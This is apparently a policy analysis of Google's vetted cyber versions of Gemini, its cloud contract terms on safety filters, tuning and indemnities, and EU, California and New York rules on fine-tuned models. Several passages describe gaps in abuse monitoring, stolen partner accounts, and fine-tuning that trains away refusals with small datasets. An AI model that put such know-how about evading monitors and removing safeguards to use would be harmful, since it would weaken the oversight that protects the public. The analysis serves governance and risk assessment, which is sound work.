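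Google does not appear to have published a separate risk assessment for any of the three cyber versions. Its safety and security report on Argon covers Fairwind in about two pages under the heading "Trusted Access". The section is in the chapter on mitigations, alongside model training and monitoring, which suggests that Google counts the vetting as a safeguard.

A single capability assessment could reasonably cover both versions of Argon, since CCLs are defined without regard to mitigations such as refusals. The cyber version may be the better one to test, because it is less likely to refuse a tester's question.

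However, the residual risk is different for each version. For the standard model, Google can point to how often it refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks. Those results are of little use for judging a model that Google has made more willing to help. The argument for the cyber version has to depend on how good the background checks are, how secure partners' accounts are and how likely misuse is to be caught. Outside readers would want to know how many applicants Google has rejected and whether it has ever removed a partner, but Google's public descriptions of the programme include neither.

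Even with Fairwind's vetting, the case for using the Framework's exception for low-risk releases would be weak unless Google gave the cyber versions to only a few partners. Hundreds of organisations using a model in their daily work are a much larger group than a few trusted testers.

### Monitoring and reserved capacity

Google Cloud's release notes classify the cyber version of Neon as a "Google Frontier Cyber Model" under section 31 of the service terms, and refer readers to the abuse monitoring guide for details. The guide has no entry for that category. It lists the cyber version of Argon under section 34, which covers Google Frontier Models, and doesn't mention the cyber version of Carbon. Google may have created section 31 later and moved all three models into it, but the guide doesn't explain what Google may log or read under that section.

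If section 31 follows the rules in section 34, Google's employees are not allowed to read the logs of customers with a Master Agreement. That would include many of the customers with the fewest cyber restrictions, because governments and telecommunications companies are more likely than small firms to have such a contract.

There is good reason to limit access to logs of a government security team's work, because they could reveal unrepaired weaknesses in the government's networks to an attacker.

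Customers can buy Provisioned Throughput for the cyber version of Neon. The minimum purchase is one unit, which provides 345 tokens per second, about half as many as a unit for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Reserved capacity suits a team that scans a large body of code for hours at a time. But requests within the reservation don't add to the bill, so if someone steals the team's login, the company may not get the unexpected bill that sometimes reveals misuse.

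### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for customers who do security work with its Claude models. On Google Cloud, an enrolled customer turns on a setting for Claude Opus 4.7 or later, or Claude Sonnet 5 or later. According to Google Cloud, the stricter Advanced AI logging rules apply to these models only when customers use them within the program.

Anthropic's arrangement therefore ties special access for security work to closer monitoring. If section 31 resembles section 34, Google's own cyber models would have weaker monitoring.

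OpenAI launched a vetted programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Google Cloud's monitoring guide doesn't link the logging of OpenAI's models to that programme, and the Advanced AI rules apply to ordinary customers as well as security teams.

### The case for defenders' access

*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) warns that AI agents are becoming able to find software vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them. A model that refuses to examine an attack slows a bank's security team, while a determined criminal can try a jailbreak or use an open model with its safeguards removed.

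The results can also help people outside the programme. Google reported that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). If one partner finds such a flaw and the manufacturer fixes it, every hospital that installs the update benefits, including those Google would not have approved.

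Google also argues that early access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools, but the head start has been short. Defenders got Argon 13 days before its general release on the Agent Platform. According to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026), Carbon went first to vetted defenders in late October. It became generally available on 10 November. Neon's standard version came out five days before its cyber version. Two weeks is enough to find flaws, but a hospital may need much longer to update equipment that it can't easily switch off. Approved defenders have a more lasting advantage in keeping a less restricted model after everyone else gets the standard one.

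### Stolen and misused accounts

Each approved organisation is another place from which access could leak. Suppose that each of 650 partners had a 1% chance per year of an intruder using its account. Google could expect six or seven such cases a year, and a year without any would be very unlikely. Even at 0.1% per partner, the chance of at least one case would be about 48%:

1 − 0.999^650 ≈ 0.48

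These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that every partner has a cyber model. It shows why strong security at a typical partner isn't enough: an attacker needs to find only one weak partner. Skilled state hackers also frequently target governments and telecommunications companies. Attackers are already interested in Gemini, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers their misuse of Gemini and other companies' AI tools.

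Phishing-resistant login makes it much harder to steal an account with a fake website. It gives less protection if malware takes over an analyst's computer after the analyst has logged in, and none against a dishonest analyst. Google can close a misused account, whereas it couldn't shut off a stolen copy of the model's weights. But the thief would still have any attack code that the model wrote before the account was closed.

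The damage therefore depends on how quickly someone notices. Automated classifiers will have trouble spotting misuse because a penetration tester's normal requests look like an attacker's. Since 30 October, customers have been able to log the model, time and number of tokens for every Gemini request without storing the text. The bank could use these logs to spot heavy use in the middle of the night. The bank is also better placed than Google to judge a suspicious request, because it knows which systems its testers are supposed to be attacking that week.

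## Who is responsible under Google Cloud's terms

Google Cloud's terms make a customer that uses Gemini, such as a bank, legally responsible for much of what happens in its applications. The customer is responsible for its filter settings and its agents, and must sometimes cover Google's legal costs.

### Shared responsibility and shared fate

Cloud companies usually call the division of security work shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, machines and software it runs, and the customer secures what it puts on them. The dividing line depends on the service. A company that rents a virtual machine has to update the operating system itself, while one that uses a ready-made email service mostly has to look after its users' accounts.

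Google calls its own approach "shared fate". Under this approach, a provider should help customers with their share of the security work, because it also suffers when they are hacked. In ordinary cloud security, Google does this with secure default settings, ready-made configurations and a programme that helps customers get cyber insurance.

For Gemini, Google's guides and contract divide the work roughly as follows.

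| Part of the system | Google | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Trains it and assesses its capabilities | Decides whether it suits the task |
| Fixed filters and abuse monitoring | Runs them | Deals with problems that Google reports |
| Adjustable filters | Supplies them and sets the default | Decides whether to use them |
| Tuned model | Runs the training and stores the result | Supplies the data and needs the rights to it |
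| Agents | Provides the tools for building them | Authorises their access and supervises them |
| Users | Can suspend the bank's access | Tries to prevent unauthorised use and reports it to Google |

Neither Google nor the bank has a stated duty to test whether a tuned model still refuses dangerous requests. The bank wrote the training data and knows what the assistant is for, but Google has the experts on weapons and cyber attacks and already tests the original model.

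The adjustable filters don't fit Google's "shared fate" model well, because Google chose to leave them off by default but the customer is responsible for the result under the contract.

### Filters, agents and prohibited uses

Under section 20(j) of Google Cloud's July 2026 service terms, the customer is "solely responsible" for its "use, non-use, or modification" of safety filters. "Non-use" covers a customer, such as a bank, that has never opened the settings. The customer is also responsible for changes Google makes on the customer's instructions, and for ignoring safety instructions or documentation.

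Section 20(j) doesn't mention the model's safety training. A bank that weakens Gemini's refusals by fine-tuning has not changed a filter in the ordinary sense, so Google would have to rely on other clauses to hold the bank responsible for any resulting damage. The terms contain several, including a general disclaimer that Gemini may give inaccurate or offensive answers.

Section 20(n) goes further for agents, making the customer solely responsible for what an agent does, for deciding whether it is fit for the task, for giving it access to data and systems, and for supervising it. This clause probably doesn't matter much if the bank's assistant only answers questions, but if it can also move money between accounts, the bank is responsible when the assistant pays the wrong person. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google extended its main restrictions on use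 to AI agents in October 2026.

The Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy forbids customers to use the services for illegal activity, violence, fraud or malware, or to allow their users to do so. The service terms add the Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI to these rules. According to ConductAtlas's summary, that policy also bans attempts to get round Google's safety systems and certain automated decisions without human supervision. The second ban matters to a bank because it covers decisions in finance that significantly harm someone's rights. Google can make exceptions, for example for scientific work or where the public benefit is substantial.

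Switching off a filter through Google's settings can hardly count as bypassing it. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests probably does count as bypassing a safeguard, even though the customer uses Google's tuning service. A customer who weakens refusals by accident has a much better defence than one who does so deliberately.

The Acceptable Use Policy could also discourage safety testing. It bans testing the services to find "limitations or vulnerabilities" unless the contract expressly permits it. Read literally, this could forbid the bank from sending dangerous requests to its own tuned model and counting the refusals. Ahmed and Iyer, who manage products at Google Cloud, advise customers to test with harmful prompts, so Google presumably doesn't object. The contract also gives customers some benchmarking rights, which Google Cloud clarified in December 2025, but it would be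 better if the contract explicitly allowed safety tests.

Three other limits restrict what customers may build:

- **Competition.** Customers can't use Gemini or its answers to develop a similar or competing product, or to create models similar to Google's. They may use the answers to tune a Google model where the service offers tuning or distillation.
- **Age.** Customers can't put generative AI in a service that is aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. A bank would have to keep its assistant out of an app for teenagers' accounts.
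- **Health care.** Customers can't use generative AI for clinical purposes or as a substitute for professional medical advice. Scheduling and other administrative work is allowed.

The health care clause also bans use "overseen by" any applicable regulatory authority. Its heading limits it to health care, but under the main contract, headings don't affect interpretation. Read literally, the clause could therefore apply to a bank whose regulator oversees its use of AI. Google can't have intended this, since it advertises PayPal as a customer, but a cautious bank might ask for written confirmation.

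### The definition of a Modified Google Model

On 29 May 2026, Google Cloud replaced the contract term "Fine-Tuned Google Model" with "Modified Google Model". In the December 2025 terms, a Fine-Tuned Google Model was an "uptrained model" that the customer created by retraining or fine-tuning a Google model on the customer's own data. A Modified Google Model is a Google model that the customer modifies using its own data and a Google AI service, through methods "such as training, distilling, or fine-tuning".

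The most obvious addition is distillation. Google opened its Gemini distillation service for early access the same month, which probably explains the timing. The words "such as" also leave room for methods that Google might offer later. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning all fit the definition, but system instructions and filter settings don't, because they don't change the model itself.

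The wording has also changed from a model that the customer "creates" to a Google model that the customer "modifies". Google owned the intellectual property under the old terms too, but the new wording makes its ownership sound more natural.

The label affects who owns a model and whether Google will defend the customer in a copyright case.

| Contract term | What it covers | Ownership | Copyright protection for answers |
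|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Google Model | A Google model that the customer has changed | Google | Yes |
| Customer Adapter Model | An adapter that the customer made with its own data | Google claims only its own earlier intellectual property | Yes, when used with an original Google model |
| Customer Model | A model that the customer owns, or built without a Google one | Google claims only its own earlier intellectual property | No |
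| Separate Offering | A model or product under separate terms, such as an open model | Google claims only its own earlier intellectual property | No |

A tuned Gemini model could arguably fall into either of the first two categories. The classification doesn't affect copyright protection, but it might affect ownership, because the bank would have a stronger claim to a Customer Adapter Model.

### The copyright indemnity

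An indemnity is a promise to defend someone against certain lawsuits and pay the costs. Under section 20(i), Google indemnifies customers against claims that an answer from Gemini infringes someone's intellectual property, but only if the answer is unmodified and comes from a paid service on Google's list. A second indemnity covers claims about the data Google used to train the original model.

Google's protection for answers extends to tuned models, unless the customer lacked the necessary rights to its tuning data. If the bank trained its assistant on a publisher's investment guides without permission, and the assistant reproduced a chapter, the protection would not cover the bank. The protection also ends if the customer should have known that an answer was likely to infringe, or keeps using it after the rights holder complains. It does not cover trademark claims over the use of an answer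 in trade.

Another exclusion applies when the customer "disregards, disables, modifies, or circumvents" filters, source citations or other tools for responsible use. This wording is hard to apply to filters that are off by default. A bank that has never changed the settings hasn't disabled, modified or circumvented the filters, but Google could argue that the bank disregarded them, since the guides describe them and any customer can turn them on.

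The bank has the better argument. Google used the word "non-use" in section 20(j) to make customers responsible for filters they leave off, but not in the indemnity, which suggests that keeping the default setting doesn't cancel the indemnity. Google's guides also describe the model's built-in safety as enough for most uses, so a customer that accepts the default is following Google's advice. California law governs the contract, and courts there can interpret an unclear clause against the party that drafted it.

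A bank that turned the filters on and later switched them off has less certain protection than one that never touched them, because it has clearly disabled something. This is true even though both banks end up with the same settings. The exclusion also doesn't require any connection between the filter and the infringement, and none of the four adjustable filters has much to do with copyright. On a literal reading, a novelist who disabled the harassment filter could lose protection against a claim that Gemini had copied a poem.

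Neither indemnity covers physical injury, financial loss or a security breach, so Google has not promised to defend the bank if the assistant helps someone make a weapon or break into a network. Section 20(n) excludes an agent's actions from the definition of generated output, so the indemnity for answers does not cover them either.

Other companies' terms in 2025 had similar exclusions. OpenAI's indemnity expressly excluded customers who did not use relevant safety features. Amazon's did not apply if the infringement would not have happened without the customer's fine-tuning, which is less generous than Google's rule. Microsoft required customers of its Azure OpenAI service to adopt certain safeguards in return for copyright protection. It also kept its content filters on by default and required approval to turn them off completely, whereas Google's were off by default. These companies may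 have changed their terms since.

### A bank's tuned assistant

Suppose the bank tunes Gemini 3.8 Flash on its help desk transcripts and leaves the adjustable filters off. The tuned model refuses less often than the original, and a visitor gets it to explain how to make an explosive. Someone is injured and sues both the bank and Google.

The bank's main contract would be the Google Cloud Terms of Service. Section numbers here come from the October 2025 text (Google Cloud, 2025), which Google has since amended several times. A large bank may have signed a separate Master Agreement with different terms.

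Google owns the intellectual property in the tuned model if it is a Modified Google Model, and the bank has sole use of the model. The bank keeps its rights in the transcripts and the application. The contract also classifies the model's answers, including the instructions for the explosive, as the bank's data.

Section 3.1 of the main terms lets Google investigate a possible breach of the Acceptable Use Policy by reviewing the customer's applications, data or projects. Section 15(b) of the service terms bars Google from accessing or using the customer's tuned model without authorisation. If the two conflict, section 3.1 appears to prevail, because section 14.16 gives the main terms priority over terms published at separate web addresses, which seem to include the service terms.

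Google therefore has a good case for looking through the bank's project, including the training file. It is less clear whether "reviewing" a project includes sending new prompts to the model in it. Google's data processing addendum takes precedence over both documents and may impose further limits. Section 3.1 refers to a violation "by the Customer", so the bank could object that only the visitor broke the rules.

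Google Cloud's addendum covers access to prompts and answers more clearly for the Advanced AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The current version lets Google store prompts and answers for 30 days, down from 60 in May. The addendum doesn't cover the bank's tuned Gemini model.

When Google learns that the bank or a visitor has breached the Acceptable Use Policy, it normally asks the bank to correct the breach. If the bank hasn't done so within 24 hours, Google can suspend its access. The bank could meet this deadline by switching back to the original model or taking the assistant offline.

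Google can suspend a customer immediately to protect its services or other customers, or if the customer has breached the service terms or section 3.3 of the main terms. Section 3.3 bans customers from breaching the Acceptable Use Policy or allowing their users to, so this exception could apply to many of the cases the 24-hour rule covers. Whether the bank "allowed" the visitor's request is debatable, because it didn't want the request but did put a weakened model on a public website with the filters off.

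Since September 2026, Google has also been able to end the contract at once if it reasonably determines that a customer's serious breach can't be cured. For example, the bank can repair its assistant, but it can't take back instructions the visitor has already read. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the old and new terms and found that customers previously had 30 days to fix a breach. Customers didn't get the same right to end the contract at once when Google is in breach.

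The bank may have to pay for Google's defence as well as its own. Section 13.2 requires customers to indemnify Google against lawsuits to the extent that they arise from the customer's application, the customer's data, or a user's breach of the Acceptable Use Policy. The injured person's claim seems to fit all three grounds, and a user's breach counts even if the bank didn't allow it.

The bank would also control the defence, although Google could appoint its own lawyers at its own expense. The bank could find the claim hard to defend, because it knows little about how Google trained the original model and can't inspect its weights.

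The bank could argue in its defence that the injury came partly from Google's model, so the indemnity covers only part of the claim. It could also cite section 13.3, which excludes allegations that arise from combining the bank's technology with material the bank didn't provide, such as Gemini. But nearly every application on Google Cloud combines the customer's technology with Google's, so this reading would leave little of the indemnity, and a court might well reject it.

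The bank could owe Google much more than it could recover from Google. Suppose the bank paid Google Cloud $400,000 in the year before the incident, and a court ordered Google to pay the injured person $10 million. If the indemnity applied in full, the bank would owe the $10 million plus legal costs, because the contract doesn't cap indemnities. If the bank sued Google over its own losses, it could normally recover at most the $400,000 it had paid, and nothing for lost profits or damage to its reputation. Google's copyright indemnity is also uncapped, but it wouldn't help the bank here.

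The visitor has no contract with Google that would change this result. The bank could try to recover the money from the visitor under its website terms, but the visitor is unlikely to have $10 million.

### What the contract cannot shift

The contract between the bank and Google determines which of them bears a cost. It doesn't bind the injured person, who never agreed to it and can still sue Google under ordinary law. If Google loses, it has to pay the victim even if the bank can't reimburse it. The contract also can't remove liability that the law doesn't allow the parties to exclude, or the duties that AI legislation places directly on Google.

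The indemnity therefore protects Google least in the cases that the Frontier Safety Framework addresses. A large bank could pay a $10 million claim, but few customers could pay the damages from an attack that killed hundreds of people. A start-up might go bankrupt over a much smaller claim.

Google's published safety commitments also remain Google's own. A customer's promise to pay for the damage doesn't make the tuned model refuse more requests.

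Customers probably can't enforce the Framework through the contract. Under section 14.15, both sides agree that they haven't relied on any statement outside the contract, and the terms for Gemini don't mention the Framework. If Google failed to carry out an assessment described in the Framework, the bank would struggle to claim a breach. Google can also change the contract, usually with 30 days' notice, and a customer that keeps using the service accepts the new terms.

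There is a reasonable argument for making customers responsible. The bank chooses the training data and decides whether the assistant is open to the public, and because it could face an unlimited bill, it has a strong reason to turn on the filters and test the tuned model. But the argument depends on the customer having read the clauses and having something to lose. The threat of a lawsuit from Google is unlikely to deter someone who opens an account to build a weapon, because that person has already accepted much greater risks.

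## Who is accountable under AI law when a customer alters a model

Among the laws that place duties on Google itself, the European Union's AI Act deals most directly with altered models. Under the Act, a company that fine-tunes Gemini almost never takes over Google's duties for the model. But a company can become responsible for a high-risk application built on Gemini even if it does no tuning. California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models and require the biggest of these developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

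### Models, systems and deployers

The AI Act regulates models separately from the applications built on them. Gemini is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The provider of such a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a model through an API or a cloud service counts as putting it on the market, so Google is the provider of Gemini.

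An AI system is a working application, such as a bank's help assistant. If the bank builds the assistant on Gemini and runs it under its own name, the bank is the provider of that system. It is also the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. If the bank instead bought a finished assistant from a software company, that company would be the provider and the bank only the deployer.

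All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also conduct adversarial and other tests, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

The law presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Google doesn't publish this figure for Gemini. Its most capable models are very likely above the threshold, but it's less clear whether the cheaper Flash models that customers can tune are. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July, a provider can't get a model out of the class by pointing to its safeguards. Google's CCLs work similarly.

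### When fine-tuning makes the customer a provider

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that did the tuning becomes the new model's provider. In its guidelines, the Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission treats the customer as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

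A customer who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A customer that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law would presume that the modified model did too. The customer would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the safety duties, which few companies outside the AI industry could carry out.

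The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the one-third test since 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026, including some rules on high-risk systems, but the one-third test comes from the guidelines, not the Act. The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

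### A tuning job in numbers

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This puts the model in the systemic-risk class. A customer would become the provider of a modified version if its tuning used more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that amount.

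An insurer tunes the model on 5,000 claims letters of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. The job processes 15 million tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^7 = 9 × 10^18 FLOP

The threshold is about 440,000 times higher. The table compares this job with two larger ones. The 1 GB file is the largest that Google Cloud accepted for Gemini 2.5 Flash and holds about 250 million tokens. The reinforcement learning job has the same number of answers and passes as Google Cloud's sample job, with 300 prompts and 2,000 tokens per answer. Its estimate includes the compute for generating the answers, which the Commission's rules on synthetic data suggest should count.

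| Tuning job | Tokens processed | Estimated compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 letters, three passes | 15 million | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.0002% |
| Reinforcement learning, 16 answers per prompt, 15 passes | 144 million | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.003% |
| A full 1 GB file, 30 passes | 7.5 billion | 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.1% |

These figures are probably too high for adapters, because the formula includes the work of calculating a change to every weight, and adapter training skips that step for frozen weights.

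Both estimates multiply by the same number of parameters, so the size of the model cancels out of the comparison. A customer crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. For this model that would be about 6.7 trillion tokens, or some 27 terabytes of text. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because a fixed one would have treated the same dataset differently depending on the size of the model.

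A real insurer couldn't do the calculation for Gemini, because it doesn't know the number of parameters or the amount of training data. It can still be confident about the answer, because even if Gemini had 10 trillion parameters, a deliberately high guess, tuning on the letters would take 9 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/37 of the lower of the two fixed thresholds.

When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to meet the test, and described the test as mainly forward-looking. A company that met it would probably be another AI developer further training an open model on its own computers.

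### What stays with Google

If the insurer isn't the provider of the tuned model, Google remains the provider of the underlying model and keeps all of a provider's duties for it. The guidelines don't specify how far those duties extend to the insurer's changes.

There are two arguments that Google's duties do extend to the tuned version. One depends on who made the change. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and the provider has to assess systemic risk throughout that life. The Commission decides case by case whether the provider or the customer has modified a model. In fine-tuning through an API, an important factor may be who controls the weights, and Google controls Gemini's. But the insurer chooses the data and orders the job, and Google's contract describes the customer as the one who modifies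 the model. Google's control of the weights is a good argument for treating the tuned version as Google's, but it may not be enough.

The other argument follows from the Commission's reason for the one-third test, which is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a change above the threshold will affect systemic risk. That implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes, and so should allow for them in its own risk assessment. For Google, this would mean finding out how typical and hostile tuning jobs affect Gemini before offering the service, but not necessarily testing each customer's version.

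Google has also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, commits signatories to safety mitigations that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. If Google relies on refusals to keep a tunable model's risk acceptable, it therefore has to consider how easily a customer could train them away. This requirement is more specific than anything in Google's own Framework.

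The chapter also requires signatories to monitor whether a model's risks are still acceptable after release, for example through user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and logging that protects privacy. They must update their report on the model if the reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold, for instance because further training has changed its capabilities or people use it in new ways. They also make it easier for companies that modify the model to report serious incidents.

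If Gemini 3.8 Flash is in the systemic-risk class, Google's decision to open it to customer tuning in November was a good time to check whether the original reasoning still held. Google's monitoring rules may also make the commitment harder to meet. By default, Google doesn't log the prompts that customers with a Master Agreement send to tuned models, so it might learn of a serious incident only if the customer reported it. The code lets signatories choose suitable methods, so this exemption isn't a breach in itself, but Google would need another source of information about those customers.

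Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they do this through a confidential system, so the AI Office may know more than the public does about how Google handles customer tuning.

A customer that builds a system on Gemini, such as a bank, can complain to the AI Office that Google has broken the Act. Google's contract doesn't give customers this right.

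### How Article 25 moves duties to the customer

A customer is much more likely to take on duties under the AI Act because of what it uses Gemini for than because of how much it trains the model. The Act has strict rules for high-risk systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The provider of such a system must, among other things, manage its risks, check the quality of its data and allow for human oversight.

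Article 25 sets out when another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists three cases:

- the company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

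The third case needs no technical change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that uses a general-purpose system through an API to build a recruiting tool. The tool sends the model a prepared prompt, a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't trained anything. A bank that used Gemini to decide on loans would be in the same position. Its help assistant would probably stay outside the high-risk rules, even if the bank had tuned it.

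Other cases are less clear. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff, and whose HR department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. This might count as changing the assistant's purpose, but a low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary users into providers. Agents make these cases harder to judge, because an agent might start doing high-risk work that nobody deliberately assigned to it.

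A bank with a high-risk system also has to watch for later changes. Under the second case, these are judged against the assessment the provider made before putting the system into service. Schnurr argues that retraining on fresh data of the same kind may count as routine, while replacing the underlying model with a newer one may be substantial if the assessment didn't anticipate it. Google retires Gemini models regularly, so a bank would be wise to plan for replacements in its first assessment.

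When the customer becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system but must help the customer. Since July 2026, the Act has listed what this help includes where relevant: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The original provider doesn't have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

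*EU AI Act News*, a July 2026 update by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that under draft Commission guidance, a system advertised as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. This gives Google a reason to exclude those uses, and doing so would leave its customers with less help. Google Cloud's terms already forbid some of them, such as clinical use, but Google presents Gemini as suitable for banks.

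The help described above comes from companies that supply a whole AI system, but customers of the Agent Platform often use only the model. The Omnibus addressed this by adding AI models to the rule on suppliers, so a bank with a high-risk system now needs a written agreement with Google on the information and technical access the bank requires. Unlike the rule for systems, this one has no opt-out. The agreement could also settle whether the bank may test its tuned model for weaknesses, since Google's Acceptable Use Policy is unclear on this.

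None of this makes the bank responsible for Google's duties on systemic risk. The high-risk rules would catch a tuned credit model that discriminated by sex or religion, as the model in Seth and colleagues' experiment did, but they aren't designed to check whether the same model would help someone make a weapon.

### When the EU can enforce the rules

The duties for models are already enforceable, but the Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to allow time for technical standards.

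| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in the safety components of regulated products |

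The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order its provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the start of these powers as the end of the grace period.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.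 The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims, including figures for compute.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes operations from the original training and any later fine-tuning or modification.

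The insurer does not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a Gemini model, even if Google had already used more than 10^26 operations to train it. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing power to train a model. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total only if the developer does it. An insurer's job of 9 × 10^18 operations is about one 11-millionth of the threshold.

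The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Google meets the revenue test, and its newest models probably meet the compute test, though it doesn't publish how much compute it used to train them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It aligns some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The threshold is again 10^26 operations, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports the same $500 million revenue test. New York therefore probably treats customers' fine-tuning as California does, but a new state office can make further rules.

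California and New York both require companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), summarises the main duty in California as drafting and implementing protocols to manage catastrophic risk. In New York, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

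A customer's changes don't release Google from this duty. But the states enforce what a developer has promised, and if Google relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to comply, it has promised very little about customer tuning. Tuning that only stops a model from refusing harmful requests wouldn't trigger a new assessment. Google could break the law by skipping a test that its Framework requires, but probably not by failing to test customers' models.

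This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. If Google promised to measure refusals after tuning and then didn't, it could face a penalty. But the penalties are small for a company of its size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in an earlier version.

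The California law also covers only catastrophic risk, which the Future of Privacy Forum defines by outcomes such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from certain events, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a bank's tuned assistant explained how to make an explosive and one person was hurt, the victim would have to rely on other laws.

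### Whether compute is the right measure

A small tuning job can do a lot of damage. The experiment that made Gemini 1.5 Pro more toxic used only 100 misleading answers to trivia questions. If each example had 100 tokens, one pass on the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model would take 6 × 10^15 FLOP, and the EU's threshold for that model is almost 700 million times as high. The loss of refusals depends mainly on what the training examples contain, which compute doesn't capture because it measures only how much training a customer has done.

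The compute threshold has a similar weakness with distillation, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. A customer can therefore transfer abilities that took a lot of compute to develop without coming near the threshold. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, 2025) summarises an early criticism that distillation, reinforcement learning and more efficient training all make compute a worse guide to what a model can do.

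Under the Commission's test, a customer who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third compute threshold only indicates when that is likely. On this reading, the Commission could decide that a small fine-tuning job designed to remove a dangerous model's safeguards had changed its systemic risk enough to qualify. In its FAQ, however, the Commission says that customers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and equates those with crossing the threshold, so such a decision looks unlikely.

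The Commission also defends the high threshold as a way to let companies build on existing models without heavy regulation. A customer can work out in advance whether a fine-tuning job is near the threshold, which would be much harder with a test based on behaviour. Measured refusal rates vary with the random seed and the choice of test, so under such a test an insurer might become the provider of a systemic-risk model by chance.

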